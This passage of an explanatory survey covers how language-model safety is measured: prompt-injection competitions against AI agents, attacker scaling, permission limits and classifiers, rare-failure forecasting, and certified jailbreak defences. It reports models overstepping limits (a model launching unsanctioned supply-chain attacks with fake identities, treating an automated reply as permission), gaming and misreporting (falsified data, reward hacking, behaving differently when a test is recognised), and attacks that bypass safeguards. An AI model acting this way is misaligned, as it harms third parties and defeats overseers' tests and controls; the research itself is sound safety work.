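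An index of this kind can help a business choose a model that refuses harmful requests but still answers harmless ones. It is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do, because a model can raise its score by answering more harmless questions while its worst weakness stays the same. Comparing open and closed models also needs care, because Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their companies' own services but runs open-weight models itself, without safety classifiers. That is realistic, since anyone who downloads a model can leave the classifiers out, but a commercial model's score may reflect the filters around it as much as the model itself.

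## Hostile instructions hidden in what AI agents read

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as an email account, a web browser or a command line. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing the next one. In the searches for universal jailbreaks, the attacker was a user typing into a chatbot to get an answer. With an agent, anyone who can put text in front of it can try to control it by hiding instructions in that text. This is called prompt injection, and NIST also calls it agent hijacking. The harm is an action, such as a payment or a file deletion, that may be complete before the user reads the agent's reply.

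Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden text that tells the agent to forward a month of internal messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand people and may need only one of their agents to comply.

Scoring tests is easier with agents because a program can often check whether the agent took the forbidden action, so fewer results depend on an automated judge's rating of text.

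### The 2025 competition

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make AI agents break their rules. Zou, Lin and colleagues describe the results in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). The agents ran on 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios. In one, an AI medical clerk had to keep other patients' records private. In another, the attacker hid text in an event listing to make a calendar assistant delete a year of appointments.

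Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model gave way in every scenario it faced.

These totals imply a success rate of about 3.4% per attempt. The paper's rates are higher because they count user sessions, which can contain several attempts. Attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions when the attacker planted instructions in outside material and in 5.7% when the attacker prompted the agent directly. For forbidden actions, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. Models may be more vulnerable to planted instructions than to direct requests, but the two kinds of attack mostly involved different scenarios, so the comparison is rough.

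Some successes followed the wording of the rules but not their intent. In a scenario where the agent was not supposed to write French, one participant got it to repeat a single French word 100 times, and the automated judge accepted this.

The researchers selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models to test how quickly agents break their rules. With one attack per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten attacks per scenario, most models did so in close to 100%. These attacks had all already worked on some model, so an attacker starting without them would need more attempts. But they also worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition, and the replay experiments cost only about $1,000.

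Between 15% and 50% of attacks transferred from one model to another, according to a summary of a talk by Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*. Attacks that had succeeded against the more robust models transferred best. Some needed hardly any rewriting for a new task. For example, one template worked in 45% to 58% of scenarios on three Gemini models.

More capable models were slightly harder to attack on average, with large exceptions. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but not correspondingly more robust, and o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different failure rates. Release date made little or no difference to robustness. Extra reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust but hardly helped o3-mini at all.

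### A second competition, with concealment

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition that allowed only planted instructions. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and then give the user a final reply that showed no sign of it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus 4.5, at least one attack succeeded in each of 13 of the 37 scenarios.

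The concealment rule lowers these rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts but successfully hid it in only about half of those. Finding out afterwards does little to help a user whose password an agent has leaked.

The correlation between capability and attack success was again weak, at −0.31. With only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.73 to 0.29, which is consistent with a strong negative correlation or none. The individual exceptions from both competitions are better evidence that a capable model can still be easy to attack, though capability may help somewhat.

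Attacks transferred very unevenly between models. The 44 attacks in the replay set that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. So a developer who tests a robust new model with attacks collected from weak ones will learn very little.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to a single planted message, because participants could see the conversation and knew which action they had to cause. The companies' external filters were also off, which was another advantage for the participants. But participants had limited time and varied in skill, so a stronger attacker with the same access could succeed more often.

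### One attempt, ten attempts, a hundred

Gray Swan, which hosted both competitions, also measures how attackers' success rate rises with repeated attempts. On one of its benchmarks, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Whether a company lets the agent read its email could depend on which of these figures it sees.

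If attempts were independent and each had a 4.7% chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in 38% of cases after ten attempts and in 99% after 100. But after 100 attempts, the attacker still had not succeeded in more than a third of cases, so some scenarios were probably much harder than others.

Later Claude models did far better on a newer version of this kind of test. Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks that transferred well between models and ran them in 37 scenarios. Anthropic reports these success rates, with its specific protections against prompt injection switched off:

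| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. The three Claude models rank in the same order in this test regardless of the number of attempts. But the attacks came from a fixed list, and the results are very different against an attacker trained on the test scenarios.

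Gray Swan built such an attacker, called Shade, and gave it 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. The next table shows how the stronger of Shade's two versions did against models with extended reasoning on. "Probes" are extra safeguards that inspect tool output and flag text that looks like a planted instruction.

| Model | Attempts that worked, no probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Attempts that worked, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
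|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 38 of 40 | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.9% | 40 of 40 | 34.1% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% | 40 of 40 | 18.2% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 36 of 40 | 15.8% | 35 of 40 |

Without probes, the attack success rate per attempt is nearly five times as high for Opus 5 as for Sonnet 5. Over 200 attempts, the difference shrinks to 40 broken scenarios for Opus 5 and 36 for Sonnet 5. With probes, Fable 5.1 has the lowest success rate per attempt, while Sonnet 5 has the fewest broken scenarios, by a margin of one that could easily be chance. On Fable 5.1, probes cut the success rate per attempt by more than three-quarters but prevented attacks from succeeding in only two of the 38 scenarios that had been broken without them.

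The choice of attacker mattered even more than the number of attempts. Shade's earlier version succeeded in 2.7% of attempts against Opus 5 without probes, compared with 90.9% for the stronger version. Opus 5 looked much safer than Fable 5 against the earlier version, but slightly less safe against the stronger one. Easy tests stop distinguishing between good models, and OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had already saturated commonly used robustness tests.

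The Fable 5.1 figures describe a product that uses two models. When a classifier detected possible cyber misuse, it passed the request to an older model, Opus 4.8, which answered about 64% of the requests in the stronger test. All the successful attacks were on requests that Opus 4.8 answered, and none were among the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered. That is encouraging, but the classifier had already diverted the requests it rated most suspicious, so the attacks that reached Fable 5.1 may have been weaker.

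Results also vary with the kind of work. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment all failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Given a stronger attacker's later results against Opus 5, the failure of all 200 coding attempts is not good evidence of immunity.

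The ranking of models can change from one scenario to the next. Jain and colleagues ranked three models in each of 21 scenarios, and agreement between the rankings was 0.21 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). They also found that pooling three attacking models produced up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as using the best one alone.

A criminal who sends one email to thousands of strangers depends mostly on the single-attempt success rate, while someone who can keep sending documents to one company depends on the success rate after many attempts. A single-attempt rate of 0.1% could mean that every email works on one agent in a thousand, or that one email in a thousand works on nearly every agent. The second is worse because an attacker could find an email that works by testing in private, then send only that one. Results from the 2026 competition suggest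 something in between, because at least half of the attacks that had beaten Claude and GPT models worked again when researchers reran them on the same model.

### Limiting what a compromised agent can do

A developer can also accept that some text will eventually fool the model, and restrict what the agent can do when that happens. An assistant that can read an inbox but has no permission to send anything cannot forward messages to a stranger, whatever instructions an email contains.

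The notation from the first section makes the advantage clear. H(x) is the expected harm from input x, and h(x, y) is the harm of output y, here an action. Suppose a program outside the model blocks every action that is not in a permitted set P. Then, for every input x,

H(x) ≤ max h(x, y), taken over all y in P.

The model's probabilities do not appear on the right-hand side, so the developer only needs to know that the blocking program works and that nothing in P is too harmful. They don't need to know how the model behaves under attack.

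Removing permissions is simple, but it also blocks legitimate uses, since an assistant that can't send email can't reply to it. CaMeL, the design that Nasr and colleagues left out of their retests, is more selective. One model writes the plan from the user's request alone. A second model, which has no tools, reads the outside material and extracts whatever the plan needs, such as a date or an address. The system tracks where each piece of information came from and checks it against security rules before each action. For example, it can block sending a private file to an address that came from an untrusted web page.

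In a 2025 evaluation by its designers, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, about one-twelfth fewer than the 84% completed by an undefended agent. The loss would be larger in tasks where the next step depends on what a document says. For example, if a user asks an agent to do whatever a colleague's email requests, the agent can't finish planning until it reads the email.

Some harmful actions also use exactly the permissions the job requires, and Dziemian and colleagues deliberately chose such actions. An agent that fixes bugs must be able to edit code, and the same permission lets it insert a security hole. Similarly, sorting email requires permission to mark messages as read, which an agent could use to hide a message about a contract deadline. These actions are in P, so the bound above gives little reassurance about them. The user could approve each one, but would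 then lose much of the time the agent was meant to save.

Anthropic's auto mode is meant to avoid that drawback by having a classifier, rather than the user, block dangerous actions. It also uses the probes that inspect incoming text. Anthropic tested it in 110 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 2.64% of attempts without these safeguards and in none with auto mode.

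The attacks in that test were developed against an older model, Opus 4.7, and were not tuned to auto mode. According to Willison (2026), the security researcher Johann Rehberger has since reported an attack on auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that works 80% of the time. A classifier that judges actions is also a model that attackers can try to fool. It can make successful attacks much rarer, but it can't rule out an action the way removing a permission does.

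### Longer tasks, several agents and informed attackers

In the 2026 competition, each agent worked for a single turn and encountered one planted text, and the attacker could not follow up. Agents that work for hours read far more material, and an early instruction could affect a much later decision. The security company PromptArmor has begun to test longer office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades, and its *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. To isolate the effect of length, however, researchers would need to run the same attacks on short and long versions of the same task.

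When agents work in teams, a compromised agent can pass the hostile text to another, which may trust a message from a fellow agent more than a web page. Researchers have demonstrated planted instructions that spread between agents this way. But participants in both competitions attacked agents one at a time, so the success rates do not measure how far one successful attack would spread.

The value of inside knowledge is also uncertain. Anthropic considers its Shade tests very permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they attack and risk detection with each attempt. But a former employee might know those details, and a customer of the same product could learn many of them. Neither competition compared attackers who had this knowledge with attackers who lacked it, so a company can't use their results to estimate how much secrecy about its setup protects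 it.

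## Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

A developer who tests a model on 10,000 prompts and sees no failures may still face thousands of them after release. If each prompt has a chance p of causing a failure, a test of n independent prompts comes out clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean test leaves plausible at 95% confidence, which is very nearly

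p = 3 / n.

If a model doesn't fail on any of n randomly sampled prompts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 10,000 prompts, the limit is about 0.03%, and at that rate 100 million uses would produce 30,000 failures. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. To lower the limit to one expected failure in 100 million uses, the developer would need about 300 million prompts without a failure.

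The rule also assumes that the test prompts come from the same mix as real use. This assumption fails when an attacker chooses the prompts, so a test with no failures limits how high the average, A, from the first section can be, but not the maximum, W. If a prompt always causes a failure but makes up only one millionth of ordinary traffic, a random test of 10,000 prompts would miss it about 99% of the time.

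### Extrapolating from the worst prompts in a test

Most tests record only whether an answer was bad. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each prompt by measuring the chance that it produces the bad behaviour, even if no sampled answer has shown it. They call this the elicitation probability, which is the same quantity as H(x) in the first section, with a harm score of 0 or 1. When the behaviour is producing one exact sentence, a tester can calculate this probability without sampling, by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to each successive token. This lets testers measure chances of one in a billion.

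Let Q(n) be the threshold such that only one prompt in n has a higher elicitation probability. The highest elicitation probability among 100,000 prompts will usually be near Q(100,000). A test of 1,000 prompts will usually include none that extreme, so the tester has to estimate Q(100,000) by extrapolation.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, provides a way to do this. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of only three types of pattern. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel type. They turn each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test:

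ln(share of prompts that score above ψ) = aψ + b.

At Q(n), the share is 1/n by definition. Solving for Q(n) gives

−ln Q(n) = C · n⁻ᵏ,

where k = −1/a and C = e^(b/a). The slope a is negative, so k is positive and Q(n) rises with n.

If p is written as 10⁻ᵈ, the formula means that d shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 exceeds 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 exceeds 10⁻⁴. Then d has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and the forecast is that it will fall by a third again with each further tenfold increase.

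| Number of prompts | d | Chance for the worst prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% | Forecast |

A tester who sampled one answer to each of these 1,000 prompts would almost certainly see no failures, but the worst of 100,000 prompts is forecast to produce a failure about one time in 60.

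### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The team used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability in separate samples of 10,000 to 90,000.

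The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Among forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were that close. Underestimates give developers false confidence. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or about 50-fold. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, or more than 3,000-fold. Many of these large errors probably involved probabilities too small to matter, since the average error in probability was below two percentage points.

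These results concern the chance that a model writes one exact harmful sentence, although it could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the team sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale keyword. Their predictions of whether the best prompt would work on more than half of tries were correct 75% of the time.

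The experiments also showed that a developer can't rely on fixing the few worst prompts. The chance that at least one user gets the harmful output can be high even when no single prompt produces it often, because many small chances add up.

The largest forecast covered about a thousand times as many prompts as the test it was based on. Companies handle billions of requests a day, so a forecast for one day based on 1,000 prompts would have to extrapolate about a millionfold. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale, but nobody has checked, and in one application they found that it tended to overestimate more the further it extrapolated.

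A bigger limitation is that the simulated attackers never adapted to the model. The method treats the worst unseen prompts as more extreme versions of the ones in the test. That is reasonable for questions that people or chatbots would write, but not for the suffixes that GCG finds, which look like gibberish and would practically never turn up in a sample of such questions. Jones and colleagues point out that searches, in contrast, can find failures too rare ever to occur in use, and can also miss failures that do occur by looking in the wrong place. A developer who wants to know about both ordinary users and attackers needs both a forecast and a search.

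### One-in-a-billion chances

Another line of work tries to measure very small probabilities directly. Wu and Hilton (2024) named this problem low-probability estimation in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. The tester specifies the exact distribution of inputs and estimates how often the model will do something too rare to find by random sampling. Wu and Hilton compared two families of methods for estimating how often a particular token would be a small model's top choice for the next word.

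The first method is importance sampling. The tester draws inputs from a different distribution, T, in which failures are common, and then weights each failure by D(x) / T(x), where D(x) and T(x) are the input's shares of the original mix and of T. Suppose T makes every risky input 10,000 times as common as it is in the original mix, and 5% of the sampled inputs cause a failure. Each failure then counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure, so the estimated failure rate is five in a million. Finding a suitable T is difficult and requires searching for inputs that trigger the failure.

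The second family extrapolates from the model's internal activity. One such method, QLD, records this activity on ordinary inputs and splits each record into the part that favours the rare target token and the rest. It then combines every first part with every second part, so 1,000 inputs yield a million combinations. Some of these may produce the target token even if none of the original inputs did.

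Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling did better than extrapolation, and that both did better than random sampling. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reran the comparison and found serious problems with both. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no triggering input at all and returned an estimate of zero. QLD tended to overestimate, because it treats the two parts of each record as independent when they may not be. Parulekar and Liu also object to how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a tester in practice would not know. (They knew them only because they had run the small models on more than four billion random inputs.)

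Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with many simulated internal states, discards those furthest from producing the target token, makes slightly altered copies of the rest, and repeats with a stricter cutoff. If a tenth of the states pass each of nine cutoffs, the estimate is one in a billion. The method was less biased than QLD, but its errors varied more from token to token. It scored better than QLD when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but worse when the scoring penalized underestimates much more heavily. A developer checking for catastrophic failures might therefore prefer QLD.

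In all these tests, the models had at most four layers and each event was a single token. Parulekar and Liu also drew their simulated states from a fitted approximation of the model's activity, and they traced some severe underestimates to a poor fit.

Two other papers from 2026 estimate how often a model's whole answer to a fixed prompt will be harmful, which is the quantity that Jones and colleagues need for each prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, drawing harmful answers from a copy of the model whose internal activity the researchers have pushed in a harmful direction. Pushing harder produces more harmful answers but makes them less like anything the original model would write, so the researchers had to balance the two effects. They checked estimates from 500 samples against 10,000 ordinary samples. *Weighted Ensemble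 Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses only the original model, pausing partway through its answers to move more of the sampling budget to those that seem to be heading towards a failure. Both methods reduce the sampling needed to assess a known prompt, but neither finds the prompts that an attacker would use.

### Failures that no attacker seeks

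Some failures happen in ordinary use without anyone trying to cause them. For example, a model may flatter a user, invent a fact or delete files it should have left alone. Sampling is the right approach for these failures, but it is difficult to make the sample realistic and large enough.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on multiple-choice questions in which one answer showed a model seeking power, resisting shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They varied the model's standing instructions across 100,000 combinations of job and personality. The average error in the forecast probability was 0.05. When none of the test instructions had made the model choose the bad answer, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the error rose to 0.14. Answers to invented multiple-choice questions may also be a poor guide to what a model does in real work.

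In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) used real conversations to forecast how often a new model would fail. They took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. The failure rate in these replies was their forecast. They then compared the forecasts with what happened after release.

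Most forecasts were within two to five times the real rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a way for a model to game its training rewards. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that behaved differently. They calculate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold without those differences.

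On average, the forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as the model before it. But they beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the failure rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the changes a developer would most want to know about in advance.

Williams and colleagues aimed to detect any new kind of misbehaviour that occurred in at least about 0.003% of conversations, which takes roughly 100,000 conversations by the rule of three. A failure just below that threshold could still occur about 3,000 times in 100 million conversations.

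OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the same approach to Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past tasks with GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, using another model to simulate the tools. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%) for severe misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system.

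The monitor found no run in either set that was part of a broader misaligned plan, the highest severity level on its scale. If it would have recognised such a run, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about one in 18,000 tasks of this kind.

### The simulations of GPT-6 Astra

AISI, the UK government's testing body, gave Astra a much harder test after a failure of its own. AISI's *Incident Report*, released in August 2026, disclosed that AI agents in a routine cybersecurity evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations without being told to. Agents from other developers had done similar things, and in some cases attacked real open-source projects.

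*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., September 2026) reports how often OpenAI's models made such attacks in simulation. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that the intended target uses. Each scenario gave the model a difficult security challenge and a list of the networks it was allowed to attack. Internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Most runs began with notes on earlier attempts, all of which had failed. Another AI model simulated every tool and website, so nothing the tested model did could reach a real system. AISI also switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which would probably have blocked much of the behaviour.

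A language model wrote 100 scenarios, and AISI ran each one five times. AISI set aside the ten that had most often led Astra to act outside its permitted bounds in early testing, and used the other 90 to measure Astra's behaviour more broadly.

Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5, though AISI ran GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios. In some runs, Astra created fake identities to deceive the project's developers, or offered harmless improvements before the malicious one. Other runs ended while the model was stuck on an earlier step, such as opening an account, so a longer test might have produced higher rates.

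AISI then added a sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, which cut full attacks on the ten selected scenarios from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. An ambiguous instruction therefore explains much of the behaviour, but not all. In those ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission in 82% of runs and got only an automated message telling it to use its best judgement. It treated that message as permission in 44% of runs.

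Astra looked about twice as safe as Sol on OpenAI's coding tasks but attacked almost five times as often in AISI's simulations. Both results can be true because they are averages over different situations. OpenAI sampled its employees' everyday work, while AISI wrote scenarios likely to bring out one kind of misconduct. AISI's 29% therefore doesn't estimate how often Astra attacks strangers in normal use, and OpenAI's 0.063% gives little idea of what Astra might do when a hard task keeps failing.

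Neither figure sets an upper bound on how badly Astra could behave. Within AISI's set, the ten selected scenarios produced attacks in 52% of runs, well above the broader average, and a larger set could contain worse ones. Repeating a scenario five times shows how consistently the model behaves in it, but not how it would behave in scenarios that nobody wrote. 450 runs of 90 scenarios without a failure would therefore be closer to 90 independent trials than to 450, and by the rule of three, the model could still fail in up to about 3% of similar scenarios. Souly and colleagues also looked for only one type of misconduct, and consider it very unlikely that they found every relevant kind. Ruling out anything worse would require a guarantee covering every possible situation, which an estimate from a sample can't provide.

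Attack rates like these also depend heavily on details that the tester controls. In an earlier version of the test, which AISI later made more realistic, Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. With clearer limits on internet access, it attacked in 2 of 500. The later 4 of 49 came from scenarios chosen because they were likely to go wrong, so the higher rate doesn't show that Astra's behaviour got worse.

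### When a model recognises a test

A forecast from a test assumes that the model will behave the same way in use. That may be false if the model can tell the two apart. Let r be the share of test runs in which it recognises the test, v its failure rate in those runs, and u its failure rate in the others. The test measures

r · v + (1 − r) · u,

while the failure rate in real use is u, provided the model never mistakes real use for a test. Suppose u is 1% and the model never fails when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the test runs, the measured rate is 0.5%. If it recognises 99% of them, the measured rate is 0.01%, a hundred times too low. Running more tests of the same kind would make this wrong answer more precise.

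Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. When the prompt explained the harm that false data would do, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. Taken at face value, that limits the failure rate under those conditions to 0.015%. But in 41% to 51% of samples across Apollo's tests, depending on how much reasoning the setting allowed, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. OpenAI reports that, given this and the short testing period, Apollo does not consider the low rates substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

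Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, if it concludes that its actions will have no real consequences. Astra sometimes gave this as a reason for attacking in AISI's simulations, so 29% could be too high an estimate for the same situations in real life. Souly and colleagues still find the behaviour concerning. Astra sometimes attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real. It also claimed to have found flaws in the simulation that did not exist, once stating that a 64-character string had only 63 characters and must therefore be fake. In earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them. A model that makes this mistake in real use could behave as badly as it did at its worst in tests, and u would no longer be the right forecast.

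Leaving out the runs in which the model mentions a test is a partial remedy. When OpenAI did this with its coding tasks, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. But this removes only the runs in which the model writes down its suspicion. OpenAI also found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it, so not mentioning a test is weak evidence that the model suspected nothing.

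Another remedy is to make the test harder to recognise. In the ChatGPT study, Williams and colleagues found that models suspected a test about as often in replayed conversations as in real ones. Tests are harder to disguise from coding agents, which can inspect the environment they run in. Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6% of OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, compared with 0.76% of the original runs, although those runs came from a mix of models. The most direct check is to repeat the measurement on real traffic after release, as Williams and colleagues did, but by then users have already been exposed to the failures.

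## What can be proved about every possible input

To rule out a failure, a developer needs a guarantee that covers inputs nobody has tried. There are far too many inputs to test them all, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens. A proof can sometimes cover all these strings with a few checks, but only if the strings share a property that the proof can use.

### Erase-and-check

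Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, found such a common feature in attacks that add text to a harmful request, as GCG does. The original request is still there, word for word. Their defence, erase-and-check, relies on a filter, which can be any program that labels a text harmful or harmless. In its simplest version, the defence handles each prompt as follows:

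1. It runs the filter on the whole prompt.
2. It erases the last token and runs the filter again, then erases the last two tokens, and so on up to a limit of d tokens.
3. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

Suppose an attacker takes a harmful request P and adds an ending a of at most d tokens. One of the shortened versions will be exactly P. Let F(P) be 1 if the filter flags P and 0 if it doesn't, and let E be the same for the whole defence. Then

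E(P + a) ≥ F(P), for every ending a of at most d tokens.

With d = 20, 21 runs of the filter are enough to prove the result for about 10⁹⁴ prompts. The result holds regardless of the attacker's skill or the search method that produced the ending.

The inequality also means that Kumar and colleagues could measure the guaranteed detection rate without running any attacks, because it equals the filter's detection rate on plain requests. Llama 2, instructed to act as the filter, flagged 92% of 520 harmful requests. The guarantee does not cover the 8% it missed. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained as a filter, flagged all 120 of its test requests. That perfect score may overstate how reliably it detects harmful requests in general. By the rule of three, 120 requests without a miss are compatible with a miss rate of up to 2.5%, and the test requests came from the same collection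 as the harmful ones used in training.

The defence's running time depends on where the attacker can put the extra text. If the text can be one block of up to d tokens anywhere in a prompt of n tokens, the defence has to try every position and length, which takes roughly n × d runs. With DistilBERT on one A100 chip, this took 0.3 seconds per prompt for blocks of up to 30 tokens. If the attacker can scatter tokens through the prompt, the defence has to try every possible subset. The time per prompt rose from 0.32 seconds for two scattered tokens to 4.59 seconds for four and 28.11 seconds for six.

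Every extra run also adds a chance of flagging a harmless prompt. In the simplest case, with endings of up to 20 tokens, the defence still labelled 97% of harmless prompts correctly using Llama 2 and 98% using DistilBERT.

Many real jailbreaks wrap the request in a story, with text before and after it. Erase-and-check can cover two added blocks in principle, but the number of runs grows as (n × d)². A 500-token prompt with blocks of up to 200 tokens would need on the order of 10 billion runs. If the attacker rewords the request, erasing text cannot recover the original.

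*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested this on six open-weight models with 100 published jailbreak prompts in fluent language, such as role-play. The attack success rate was exactly the same regardless of how many tokens erase-and-check erased. This result is consistent with the theorem, which never covered such prompts, but it shows how easily an attacker can avoid the theorem's guarantee.

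### Certificates that allow changed words

Later work lets the attacker make small changes to the request itself. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, used randomised smoothing. The defender makes many copies of a prompt, hides each token in each copy with probability β, and runs a harm detector on the copies. The prompt's score, g, is the average of the results, and the defender blocks the prompt if g reaches a threshold.

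Suppose the attacker changes d tokens of prompt x to produce x′. In a fraction βᵈ of the copies, all the changed tokens happen to be hidden, so the detector sees the same text as it would have seen without the attack. Only the other copies can differ, which gives

g(x′) ≥ g(x) − (1 − βᵈ).

If β is 0.1 and the detector flags every copy of the original, the score cannot fall below 0.01 after two changes or 0.0001 after four. These guarantees are useful only if the threshold is below those scores. Chen and colleagues set it at 0.000046, so the defender blocks a prompt if about one copy in 22,000 looks harmful. When they recalculated some of their results with a threshold of 0.1 or 0.5, the average number of changes covered fell to zero. They chose the low threshold using harmless prompts from one benchmark, and say that these prompts don't provide an independent estimate of how often the system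 would block honest users.

With GPT-4o as the detector, the certificate covered an average of 2.00 changed tokens on 50 harmful requests. A variant that replaces tokens at random instead of hiding them covered 2.02. In a separate test with Llama-3-8B, the defender added padding after the request, and the random-replacement variant covered an average of 6.41 replaced tokens in the region it smoothed. This average does not mean the certificate covers every six-token ending an attacker might add.

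The meaning of the text limits how many changes a certificate should cover. Changing the verb and the object of a short harmful request can make it harmless, and a good detector should then stop flagging it. Chen and colleagues judged by hand that their requests could undergo an average of 2.12 changes before becoming harmless, so certificates covering two tokens were already close to the limit. When they repeated each request five times to make longer prompts, the estimated limit rose to 14.60 changes, but the best certificate with Llama-3-8B covered only 6.84.

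In the same study, an attack with full access to the system, using 20-token endings, broke almost every defence that didn't use randomness but succeeded only 12% to 38% of the time against the randomised ones. Chen and colleagues don't take the lower rate as proof of robustness, because randomness also makes working endings harder to find, as Athalye and colleagues had found with images. Some of the untried endings probably work, but the certificate is too narrow to be used to work out how many.

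A certificate that covers a huge number of prompts can sound stronger than it is, because those prompts may all be small edits of one text. For example, a 50-token prompt has about 3 trillion variants that differ from it in exactly two tokens. *AdaptDel* (2025) increased the median size of the set of certified texts by up to 30 orders of magnitude, but for classifiers used in tasks such as spam detection.

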